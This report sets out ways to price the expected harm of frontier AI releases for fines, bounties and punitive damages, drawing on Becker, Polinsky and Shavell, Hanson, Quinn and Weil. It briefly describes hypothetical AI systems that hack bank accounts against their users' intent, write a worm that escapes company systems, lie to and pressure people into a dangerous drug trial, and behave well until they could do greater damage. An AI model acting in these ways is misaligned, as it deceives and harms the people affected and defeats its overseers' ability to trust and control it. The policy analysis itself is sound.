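# Pricing the expected social harm of frontier AI releases for regulatory penalties

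## What a penalty for an unsafe AI release is meant to do

A penalty for an unsafe AI release is money that a public authority charges a developer for making a dangerous model available to others without adequate precautions. Its main purpose is to change what developers do before the next release, and punishing the last one is secondary. The amount is hard to set because, when the regulator has to decide it, the model will usually have hurt nobody yet and may never do so. The regulator must therefore put a price on possible harm and allow for the breaches it will never hear about.

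### What a release is, and when one is unsafe

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as both writing software and answering expert questions in chemistry. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had earlier defined frontier models by the danger they might pose, for example by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. They did not think that any model in use in 2023 had reached that point.

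A release makes a model available to users outside the company that developed it. The developer can offer the model as a chatbot, as a paid connection for other companies' software, or as a file that anyone may download. Use inside the company is called internal deployment.

The risk of a release depends a good deal on the safeguards the developer adds to the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first judged its Mythos class of models so disruptive that no existing safeguards would be enough, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that version has safeguards to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Engadget's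 *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, prompts on some topics go to a less capable model. Anthropic said that this happens in under 5% of sessions and sometimes affects harmless requests. Because safeguards can delay a release and give some customers worse answers to harmless questions, a developer in a hurry has a reason to leave them out.

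To an economist, a release is unsafe if the developer left out a precaution that was worth its cost. Defining "unsafe" as "able to cause harm" would rule out every release, because every capable model can do some damage. *Liability for Accidents* (2008), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the standard version of the economist's test. In it, x is what a party spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. The right level of care is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. Spending less leaves a risk that would have been cheaper to remove, and any spending beyond that level costs more than the expected harm it prevents.

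*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses hypothetical cases to show what a missing precaution might look like. In one, a company releases a model without testing it carefully for misuse, and within months a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. In another, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The paper also describes a disaster that happens without a release, when researchers testing a model have it write a worm that escapes the company's systems.

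### Why a developer takes too much risk

In the case of the criminal's worm, the developer keeps the revenue from its model and strangers pay for the damage. Economists call this an externality, an uncompensated cost that an activity puts on third parties and that market prices do not reflect. Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920, using factory smoke as an example, and argued that a tax could sometimes correct the problem. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply it to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They write that when a new model makes hacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and developers do not fully count those costs when deciding on a release.

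A firm can underinvest in safety without intending harm. If it weighs only its own costs and gains, it stops adding safeguards once the next one would cost more than it saves the firm, even though several more might still be worth their cost to society. Competition adds to the pressure because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

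Markets supply some of the missing incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. The supplier therefore gains from safety even though customers don't blame it for the bad advice. It may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the whole benefit. The paper's analysis leaves out catastrophes, and it is hard to see how the same incentive could apply to them, because it depends on paying customers who can take their business elsewhere. Patients whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack, for example, were never the developer's customers.

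One reasonable objection to basing a penalty on harm alone is that AI also produces benefits developers cannot charge for. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer who pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a release society would have wanted. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should subsidise those benefits directly rather than let firms impose risk on other people as a hidden subsidy. Weil seems right where the choice is whether to add a safeguard, since a safeguard that leaves the useful parts of a model alone deprives the public of little. The objection is stronger where the only way to reduce the risk is to keep the model off the market.

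### Expected harm

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's damage multiplied by its probability, given the evidence the developer had when it decided to release. In Weil's example, a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion is an expected harm of $2 billion.

A regulator that acts before any damage has occurred has no better basis for a penalty than expected harm, even though the actual damage will almost never equal it. A penalty based on actual damage would be zero, and one based on the worst case would stop releases with a tiny risk along with the reckless ones. A penalty equal to expected harm makes the developer weigh the risk as society would. It also keeps luck from affecting the penalty, since a developer who skipped a safeguard and caused no harm took the same risk as one who skipped it and did cause harm.

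Penalizing an act before it causes harm can also deter people who own too little to pay for the harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, supposes an act that brings someone a gain of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, for an expected harm of 100. If the law waits for the harm, it deters only people who own at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, which equals the gain. A charge of 100 that always applies to the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50.

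### A release in dollars

This report uses the following example throughout so that readers can compare the approaches on the same facts. All the numbers are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A developer is about to release a frontier model and can fit a safeguard or skip it. Skipping it saves $100 million and leaves a profit of $300 million. Fitting it cuts the chance that the release causes $50 billion in damage to other people from 1% to 0.1%. That $50 billion is fifty times the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The chance that a regulator both discovers and punishes the missing safeguard, called the detection probability, is 25%.

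| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | $200 million | $300 million |
| Chance of $50 billion in damage | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm to others | $50 million | $500 million |
| Profit minus expected harm | $150 million | −$200 million |

The safeguard costs $100 million and prevents $450 million of expected harm, so society is $350 million better off with it. On these figures society would even prefer no release at all, worth zero, to a release without the safeguard. (The table leaves out what users gain from the model. If the safeguard does not spoil the product, that gain is the same in both columns and the $350 million stands, though a large enough gain would make even the unsafe release better than none.)

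A developer that faces no penalty considers only the top row, which shows $300 million without the safeguard and $200 million with it, so it skips the safeguard. The example assumes that the developer bears none of the damage, which is a little harsh because it would bear some share through lost customers and lawsuits. But it would add the safeguard voluntarily only if that share exceeded 22%, or $100 million out of $450 million.

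### Fines, damages, taxes and bans

A fine is a charge that a public authority can impose for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach causes harm. In Shavell's example, a hotel that is required to install sprinklers operates without them and is fined even though it never burns. For an AI release, the rule would be to fit the safeguard. The regulator catches only one breach in four, so the fine has to be larger than it would need to be if every breach were caught. The harm-based fine accounts for this by dividing expected harm by the probability of detection.

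Damages are money that a court orders a developer to pay to people it has harmed, after they sue. The court has to establish what happened, but it mostly doesn't have to estimate what other harm was possible. Shavell (2011) argues in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that this is the great advantage of lawsuits over taxes, and that their weakness is the chance that injurers escape suit. With AI, that chance may be high. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved.

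In the example, the safeguard costs $100 million. A developer certain to pay the full $50 billion if the damage occurred would install it, because doing so would cut its expected bill from $500 million to $50 million. A developer with only $5 billion to lose would skip it, because the safeguard would reduce its expected bill by only $45 million, from $50 million to $5 million.

Taxes and insurance premiums charge for the risk itself, without requiring a finding that anyone broke a rule. Shavell shows that a fair premium equals the probability of the accident times the harm, provided the insurer can see how careful its client is. Such an insurer would charge $500 million to cover the release without the safeguard and $50 million with it, and the developer's accounts would then match the bottom row of the table. But it is hard to know what to charge. Weil notes that a ton of carbon dioxide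 adds a fairly transparent amount to climate risk, whereas the amount that a given decision at an AI company adds to AI risk is harder to determine.

A ban forbids a release instead of charging for it. A softer version forbids release until a regulator approves it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) prefer something close to this over a tax, because developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe them. Shavell favours prevention where sanctions work badly, either because culprits are hard to catch or because they have too little to lose. Society gets its $150 million if the regulator bans only the release without the safeguard, but nothing if it bans the model outright. The regulator still needs some idea of the risk to choose sensibly between the two. Weil observes that any programme to reduce AI risk relies, at least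 implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is.

### Where the positions part

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what the system costs to run. The dispute over frontier AI involves similar factors, but running costs matter less and very rare disasters matter much more.

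The example's 1% chance of a $50 billion harm is an assumption, and whether the safeguard is worth requiring depends on it. If the true chance without the safeguard were 0.2%, lowering it to 0.1% would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, less than the safeguard's $100 million cost. The safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance without it is above 0.3%. A regulator who cannot tell 0.2% from 1% does not know whether it is correcting a market failure or forcing developers to waste money.

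An estimate of expected harm can depend heavily on the tail, the outcomes of very low probability and very great damage. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of $500 trillion in damage to the example doubles the expected harm without the safeguard to $1 billion. There is no record of past disasters that could show whether the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred million. Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative, but leaving the tail out counts its expected harm as zero.

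The example's 25% chance that a regulator would catch the breach is another guess. Developers know what went wrong during development and how a model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never reaches outsiders. If the true chance is 5%, a harm-based fine that assumes 25% is one-fifth of what it should be.

A developer is judgment-proof when a penalty exceeds its assets, and raising the penalty further adds no deterrence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers have this problem in its traditional form. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, however, that liability for an existential disaster is useless because nobody would be alive to pay it. It proposes that the developer put up the money before it deploys the system.

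## The case for a fine equal to expected harm divided by the chance of detection

A developer that expects a regulator to catch one breach in four will treat a fine of $500 million as a cost of $125 million. In the running example, that is still more than the $100 million it saves by skipping the safeguard. But a developer whose safeguard cost $130 million would skip it, even though it would prevent $450 million of expected harm. Dividing the fine by the detection probability corrects for this.

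### Deriving the rule

Jeremy Bentham proposed essentially this formula in 1789. The modern theory begins with the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. Becker counted society's loss from offences as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders, plus the cost of catching and punishing them. If catching offenders cost nothing and never failed, the loss would be smallest when the fine equalled the harm that one more offence does to other people, because anyone who still offended would gain more than everyone else lost.

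Regulators miss many violations. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) derives a fine that accounts for this. Let g be the offender's gain, h the harm, p the probability of detection and f the fine. An offender who cares only about the average outcome breaks the rule when g is greater than pf, the expected fine. The act is socially desirable only when g is greater than h. These two conditions match when pf = h, so the right fine is f = h/p. If the harm is $1,000 and the probability of detection is 25%, the fine is $4,000 and the offender expects to pay $1,000. If an act only risks harm, h is the expected harm and the argument is unchanged.

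In the running example, h is $500 million and p is 0.25, so the harm-based fine is $2 billion. A gain-based fine divides the $100 million that the developer saves by the same p, which gives $400 million.

| Fine for skipping the safeguard | Expected payment | Developer's expected profit if it skips | Developer's profit if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 million | $200 million |
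| Gain-based, $400 million | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Harm-based, $2 billion | $500 million | −$200 million | $200 million |

Under the harm-based fine, the developer is much better off buying the safeguard. The unsafe release would lose the developer $200 million, the same amount society would lose, so the developer now has to take the harm to strangers into account. The gain-based fine leaves the developer indifferent, and a regulator would need to raise it slightly to make the safeguard the better choice.

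A harm-based fine deliberately lets a developer pay and go ahead if it gains more than the expected harm. People often object that fines put wrongdoing up for sale. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, which for stealing a car might be six months in jail.

### Harm or gain

Suppose a second developer would earn $1 billion from its model without the safeguard but only $400 million with it, because the safeguard spoils much of the product. The risks are the same as before. Fitting the safeguard would cost $600 million and prevent $450 million of expected harm, so society is better off without it. Under a harm-based fine, the developer would skip the safeguard and accept an expected payment of $500 million. A gain-based fine would be $2.4 billion ($600 million divided by 0.25) and would push the developer to fit the safeguard anyway.

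Sometimes a regulator doesn't need this flexibility. Becker noted that if every offence does more harm than it brings in gain, and enforcement is free, penalties should be high enough to stop all offences. The exact size of the harm then no longer matters, and the fine can be based on the offender's gain. This is attractive for frontier AI because engineers can estimate what a safeguard costs without anyone having to price a biological attack. The regulator still has to be confident that the safeguard's benefit exceeds its cost, but it doesn't need to know by how much.

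A fine based on the offender's gain fails to deter if the regulator underestimates that gain even slightly. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, imagine an act that brings someone $1,000, which a court underestimates at $950. The offender still gains $50 after the fine and so commits the act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. In the running example, a regulator that estimated the developer's saving at $95 million would set a fine of $380 million. The developer would then be $5 million better off skipping the safeguard, while everyone else would bear $450 million in expected harm. The developer also knows its own costs better than the regulator does and has an incentive to understate them. The harm-based fine would still deter the developer if the regulator estimated the expected harm at $110 million instead of $500 million.

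Polinsky and Shavell also calculate the welfare lost to such errors in a hypothetical population of a million people, whose gains and harms each range evenly from $1 to $100. When courts misjudge both by at most $1, and people know the errors in advance, gain-based liability loses 32% of the welfare that perfect enforcement would achieve, while harm-based liability loses less than 1%. If courts misjudge harm by up to $25 and gain still by only $1, gain-based liability loses 35% and harm-based liability loses 4%.

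That is a strong result, but it assumes that errors in estimating harm are small by the standards of AI, where an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. When offenders can foresee the errors, the paper's proof that harm-based liability is better holds only if the errors in harm are small enough. The gain-based fine can also be improved easily by multiplying it. The US racketeering statute, for example, allows fines of up to twice the gross profits of the offence. Doubling the fine in the running example gives $800 million, which deters the developer unless the regulator has underestimated the developer's saving by half or more. A multiplied gain-based fine seems the better choice for a regulator that is sure a safeguard is worth requiring but has only a vague idea of the harm. The harm-based fine is worth using where some developers might have a good reason not to comply.

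### Fining the release or fining the damage

A regulator could fine a developer for releasing the model without the safeguard, or wait and fine it only if damage follows. The fine for the unsafe release would be $2 billion. The fine for the damage would have to be $50 billion even if the regulator were certain to trace the damage to the developer, and $200 billion if it had a one-in-four chance of doing so. As in Shavell's example of an act with a 10% chance of harm, the smaller fine can deter a developer that could not pay the larger one.

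Ease of proof can favour fining either the unsafe act or the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an inspector may find it easier to check how an oil company maintains its ships than to notice a leak at sea, while police will catch a driver who crashes more easily than one who merely speeds. Both approaches can be difficult with AI, because a missing safeguard is hidden inside a company and the cause of visible damage may be unclear. The best argument for waiting until harm occurs, which Shavell makes for lawsuits, is that the regulator can measure the actual harm and doesn't have to defend the 1% probability estimate.

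In practice the two fines can be the same. If the regulator learns of missing safeguards only by investigating disasters, its chance of catching this breach is at most 1%, the chance that the disaster happens. At 1%, the formula gives $500 million divided by 0.01, or $50 billion, which equals the fine on the damage. A fine on the release is therefore a separate policy only if someone looks for breaches before a disaster happens.

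### Enforcement costs, strict rules and mistakes

Becker thought offenders should pay the cost of catching them as well as for the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell add the cost of imposing the fine, k, to the fine itself, making it h/p + k. In their example, a case that costs $500 to bring raises the $4,000 fine to $4,500. This hardly matters for frontier AI, because a case that cost the regulator $20 million would raise the fine from $2 billion to only $2.02 billion. The formula leaves out the developer's own legal bills because the developer already pays them.

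Because enforcement costs money, a regulator could save by catching fewer breaches and imposing a larger fine for each. A $5 billion fine with a 10% chance of detection costs the developer $500 million on average, the same as a $2 billion fine with a 25% chance, but it requires fewer inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that if offenders care only about the average fine, the cheapest policy is the largest fine they can pay, with a low chance of detection. They add that many scholars find this unrealistic, and that the case for it weakens if offenders dislike risk.

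Inspecting less and raising fines to compensate looks like bad advice for AI releases. The saving on inspectors is small compared with $450 million of preventable harm. An inspector who finds a missing safeguard early can also get it added before anyone is hurt, a benefit the economic model leaves out.

The fine described so far applies only to a developer that breaks a rule, which economists call fault-based liability. Under strict liability, the developer pays for expected harm however careful it was. A fault-based rule charges nothing for the 0.1% risk that remains after the developer fits the safeguard, so a careful developer would release a model that earned only $30 million even though the release carried $50 million of expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about drivers, who will drive too many miles if they pay only for careless accidents. The problem is worse for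 activities that are more dangerous even when done properly.

A regulator could fix this with two charges. Releases are public, so it could bill every developer $50 million for the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. Whenever it found the safeguard missing, it would add a fine of $1.8 billion, which is the extra $450 million in expected harm divided by the 0.25 chance of detection. A careful developer would pay $50 million and a careless one would expect to pay $500 million, so each would expect to pay an amount equal to the harm it was likely to cause. However, the regulator would need a decent estimate of the risk from every release, including the safe ones.

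The exact size of the fine matters less under fault-based rules. Any fine above $400 million makes the developer in the example comply, and a much larger one does no damage because the developer can avoid it by complying. This holds only if the regulator makes no mistakes. Suppose it examines one release in four, wrongly clears 10% of the unsafe ones it examines and wrongly fines 10% of the safe ones. Skipping the safeguard then raises the chance of a fine from 2.5% to 22.5%. For skipping to add $500 million to the expected fine, the fine has to rise to $2.5 billion, and a developer that complies still expects to pay $62.5 million. Some developers would stay out of the market, and others would spend too much on precautions to avoid being wrongly fined.

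### Hanson's fine-insured bounties

The approach so far relies on the regulator to find the breach. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would open that job to anyone who wants it. His *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018) proposes that private parties detect, prosecute and punish crimes throughout criminal law, while governments still decide what counts as a crime and courts still decide who is guilty.

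The scheme in Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019) begins with a fine for almost every crime. The fine equals the best estimate of the social harm from one more crime of that type, divided by the chance of detecting it, plus enforcement costs. This formula comes from Becker and from Polinsky and Shavell.

Few people could pay such fines, so Hanson would require everyone to carry insurance that pays them. He suggests cover of at least a few million dollars for an ordinary person. The insurer pays any fine and can bargain with its client over ways to avoid fines. A client might accept monitoring or a curfew in return for a lower premium, or agree in advance to go to prison if convicted. In his lecture slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson adds that an insurer could drop a client only at a known renewal date. Under this system, going without insurance is the only crime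 that needs an official punishment other than a fine.

In the running example, an insurer that knew the safeguard was missing would want at least $500 million to cover the risk of the $2 billion fine. If it could confirm that the safeguard was in place, it could charge very little, so a developer that wanted the cheap policy would have to let the insurer check.

The last part of the scheme is the bounty, which the state pays to the first person who proves the crime in court. Bounty hunters pay for their own investigations and are liable for any harm they do while investigating. A large bounty gives them a reason to look for crimes. It is a separate amount from the fine, which, when large, gives insurers and their clients a reason to prevent crimes. Hanson suggests that the bounty could grow with the time since the crime, so that easy cases earn little and hard ones eventually attract someone.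 The main aim is to break the "blue wall of silence", the habit among police officers of covering for one another, which is much harder to keep up if any outsider can earn a large sum by exposing a corrupt officer.

Hanson expects the fine to be much larger than the bounty. Competition would push hunters' spending up towards the bounty, and the fine has to cover that spending as well as the harm from the crime. If the fine and the bounty were close, most of the crime's social cost would come from the hunting, and society might do better to legalise the crime.

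However, a bounty smaller than the fine gives the hunter and the insurer a reason to make a secret deal. If a hunter with good evidence stands to gain a $500 million bounty in court and the insurer stands to lose the $2 billion fine, any secret payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

Hanson lists several obstacles to such deals. The insurer can't be sure that another hunter won't turn up with the same evidence, or that this one won't come back for more. The supposed blackmailer may have no evidence and be recording the conversation to get some. Even so, Hanson concludes that if the fine is to be much larger than the bounty, say more than three times as large, the law would have to ban these deals and most other contact between hunters and insurers. Under such a ban, a hunter who sees a crime coming could not sell the insurer a warning, and might wait for the crime and collect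 the bounty. Hanson accepts this because insurers will often be the first to spot trouble.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, treat blackmail as an odd form of law enforcement, since the offender still pays and only the recipient changes. That is fair as far as deterrence goes, although the offender pays less than the full fine. It is much less reassuring when the offence is ongoing, because if a developer buys a hunter's silence, the model stays on the market without its safeguard.

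### Quinn's extinction bounties

Andrew Quinn's short essay *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent* (2023), which Quinn labelled a "hare-brained scheme", proposes using Hanson's scheme to stop dangerous AI development. Quinn imagines that Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in. Someone who worked alone might escape notice, but each new colleague could inform on them.

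A more developed version appears on Quinn's website, Extinction Bounties. Hanson wanted to reform all of criminal law, but Quinn limits the scheme to technologies that might end civilisation, arguing that such strong enforcement would be oppressive for everyday offences. In the version for AI, described in Extinction Bounties' *The Goal*, the law would set very large fines for developing prohibited systems, and the first person to expose a violation would collect a bounty from the fine. AI companies would need insurance against the fines, and their insurers would audit them closely. An engineer thinking of joining a reckless project would have to worry that any co-worker might report it, and might also struggle to get insurance.

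Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* cites aviation as a precedent for the insurer's role, since underwriters routinely refuse to cover airlines that fall short on maintenance and training. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* cites American whistleblower awards as a precedent for the bounties. Michael Bawduniak, a former Biogen employee, received about $266 million after the drug company settled a kickback case for $900 million in 2022. Both precedents are useful, but neither includes the whole scheme. Airlines' insurers mostly worry about crashes, which they have seen many times, and the whistleblower awards don't involve insurers.

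Quinn's proposal also departs from the formula it starts with. *The Goal* calls for fines that match expected harm, but even a tiny chance of human extinction would make such a fine too large to impose on anyone. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* therefore considers around $1 million, which bounty hunters could claim again if the work continued, in the extreme case once per person per day. Quinn reasons that people able to build frontier models have plenty of other good careers available, so a fine could be far smaller than the harm and still persuade them to switch.

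This is in effect a gain-based fine. It aims to make the work unprofitable, and it suits someone who thinks the work is never worth its risk. For a team of 300, one day at that rate would eliminate the $300 million profit in the running example. The fine would be of little use to a regulator that wanted safer releases and was happy to see safe ones go ahead.

### Objections to paying private enforcers

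Landes and Posner raised the main economic objection long before Hanson wrote, in response to a 1974 proposal by Becker and the economist George Stigler to let private enforcers keep the whole fine. A high fine lets a government spend less on detection, but it gives private enforcers who keep the fine a reason to spend more. If hunters received the entire $2 billion, they might work hard enough to raise the detection probability from 25% to 75%. The developer would then expect to pay $1.5 billion for $500 million of harm. Cutting the fine to correct this would also cut the hunters' pay, and some would leave.

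Hanson avoids this by setting the bounty separately from the fine, so a government can pay hunters less without charging offenders less. But Quinn gives the informer the whole fine in both the Arkansas example and the $1 million version, so the objection applies to both. Giving the informer the whole fine also creates a loophole, because people who turn themselves in pay the fine to themselves. *The Gist* counts this as an advantage, because it gives members of a criminal group a reason to confess before someone else does. For a company it looks more like a way to escape the penalty, since the owner could report the company and keep the money. Hanson's rule is better here, because offenders who turn themselves in quickly pay a lower fine and nobody collects a bounty.

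A bounty well below the fine brings back the problem of secret deals. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine and offers $15 million to a hunter who could officially claim only $10 million. No ratio of bounty to fine prevents both secret deals and wasted investigation. For AI, a larger bounty is probably better, because some wasted investigation does much less harm than leaving a dangerous model in use.

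Polinsky and Shavell have other doubts about private enforcement. Hunters may duplicate one another's searches. They may not build shared tools such as fingerprint databases, because they can't capture the full benefit. And gathering evidence sometimes takes force, which states rarely want to let private parties use. The first two problems seem less serious for AI companies, where the most likely hunters are employees who already know what happened. The third is harder to dismiss, because an outsider can't find out whether a model has a certain safeguard without access to the company's systems, and Hanson says he is unsure how to handle hunters' powers over private information.

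Bounties may also encourage false accusations. Hunters get nothing unless they win in court, which should discourage baseless claims, and Becker and Stigler would have made an unsuccessful enforcer pay the defendant's legal costs. Neither rule stops someone from creating a real violation. Hanson acknowledges that hunters might induce crimes to earn bounties, and an employee with the right access could switch off a safeguard and then report the violation. Hanson relies on sceptical courts to reject invented evidence, but scepticism won't help much when the evidence is genuine. Denying bounties to anyone who took part in the breach would be a better protection, although it would also exclude some of the people who know most about it.

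Quinn worries most about frightening researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. *The Catches* replies that careful policy design can prevent this, but *The Goal* would leave the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy", with current models allowed and more powerful ones probably not. A definition that vague is a poor basis for a fine that could bankrupt someone, especially when hunters can profit from reading it broadly. A rule that named the required safeguard, as in the running example, would let honest developers make sure they were safe from the hunters.

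## The case for collecting the cost through lawsuits over smaller harms

Hanson and Quinn would pay outsiders to find dangerous releases, whereas Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely on people who already have a reason to sue because an AI system has hurt them. The developer would pay their damages, plus a charge for the much larger harm that the release could have caused but didn't.

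### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which nobody could collect damages. *Your AI Breaks It?*, also by Weil, gives the example of a model that kills a million people. The damages would exhaust any insurance policy and exceed what the developer could pay. After a larger disaster, there might be no working court.

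Courts mostly award compensatory damages, which aim to leave victims as well off as if nobody had hurt them. Sometimes they add punitive damages, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for risk. If a model caused a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one, the developer would pay for both the harm and the risk.

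Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it lies to people and pressures them into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

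How close this came to causing worse harm depends on the system. A system that could do little besides run trials never posed a risk of anything worse. A more capable system with longer-term goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage, and its developer probably couldn't have ruled that out.

The proposal needs a line between compensable and uninsurable harm. Weil's paper sets it at $1 trillion, but in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. Weil would start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage. With the line at $10 billion, the $50 billion disaster in the running example is uninsurable, so the whole $500 million of expected harm is included in the punitive damages.

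### Why Weil wants strict liability

Before a court can award anything, it has to find the developer liable. The usual route is negligence, which requires victims to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented their injury. Weil expects courts to define reasonable care narrowly. For example, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

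For AI, the narrow question would be whether the developer used well-established safety techniques. Suppose OpenAI did all the standard testing before a release and someone then got around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Applied to AI, it would charge developers for the risk that remains after reasonable care and reward them for inventing new precautions. That reward matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, and a negligence rule requires only precautions that already exist.

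Judges may not agree to this. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually don't hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. The second practice is a serious obstacle to holding developers strictly liable for models that anyone can download. Weil told AXRP that courts could extend strict liability to AI without a radical break from existing law, but probably won't by default.

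Even Weil thinks strict liability for every misuse of a model would go too far, because it could keep useful models off the market. Weil said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* in 2025 that when a criminal defeats reasonable safeguards, the court should ask whether releasing the model was good for society overall.

### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff should receive:

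S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

The table defines each term and gives it a value. The values are for a hypothetical case in which a jury considers a release like the one in the running example and estimates the uninsurable harm a little low, at $400 million instead of $500 million.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the release | $400 million |
| CP | Compensable harm that this plaintiff suffered | $2 million |
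| CT | All the compensable harm expected from the release | $20 million |
| EP | How far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk | 0.4 |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the compensable harms | 0.8 |

EP and EA are elasticities, or ratios of two percentage changes. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

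The plaintiff suffered a tenth of the compensable harm, so CP/CT is 0.1. The injury's connection to the uninsurable risk is half the average, so EP/EA is 0.5. The punitive damages are therefore $400 million × 0.1 × 0.5, or $20 million. If EA gives larger harms more weight, the remaining $380 million in punitive damages is for the other $18 million of compensable harm.

A developer can't reduce this bill much by preventing only the small harms. Suppose it halves them without reducing catastrophic risk. CT falls to $10 million and N stays at $400 million. A plaintiff with a $2 million injury now gets $40 million instead of $20 million, but there are half as many such injuries, so the punitive damages still total $400 million. The developer saves only $10 million in compensation. Halving N would save it $200 million, even if every small harm still happened.

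CT is the harm the release was *expected* to cause, but Weil suggests that courts could estimate it by adding up the harm the model actually did. Punitive damages would then total $400 million if anyone gets hurt and nothing if nobody does, so a developer with a 10% chance of hurting anyone would pay only $40 million on average. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because $2 billion is the right total only if some small harm was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the victims should have received $20 billion in total.

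### How a court would find N

Weil would calculate N from model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it, and another to estimate the chance that a capable model would do so. If those chances were 20% and 5%, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 1%, and a $40 billion catastrophe would add $400 million to N. The total is a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some routes.

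Like any expected harm, N depends on what the developer knew or should have known at the time of the release. This weakens one of Weil's arguments for lawsuits, that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen the model fail. The jury can't raise N simply because an accident happened, though experts can learn from the failure which routes to examine, and perhaps what careful testing would have found.

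American law also undervalues deaths for this purpose. In nearly every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but not for what the dead person lost. Weil said on AXRP that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since there would be no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but wants legislatures to make damages include the value of a person's life to that person.

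Juries would hear rival experts and decide the size of the award. Weil isn't very worried about their mistakes, because a developer deciding on a release responds to the average award it expects, and random errors cancel out. That is true only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $500 million, but half of juries would award $100 million and half $900 million. If a court can collect no more than $500 million, the developer expects to pay only $300 million, because the high awards no longer make up for the low ones.
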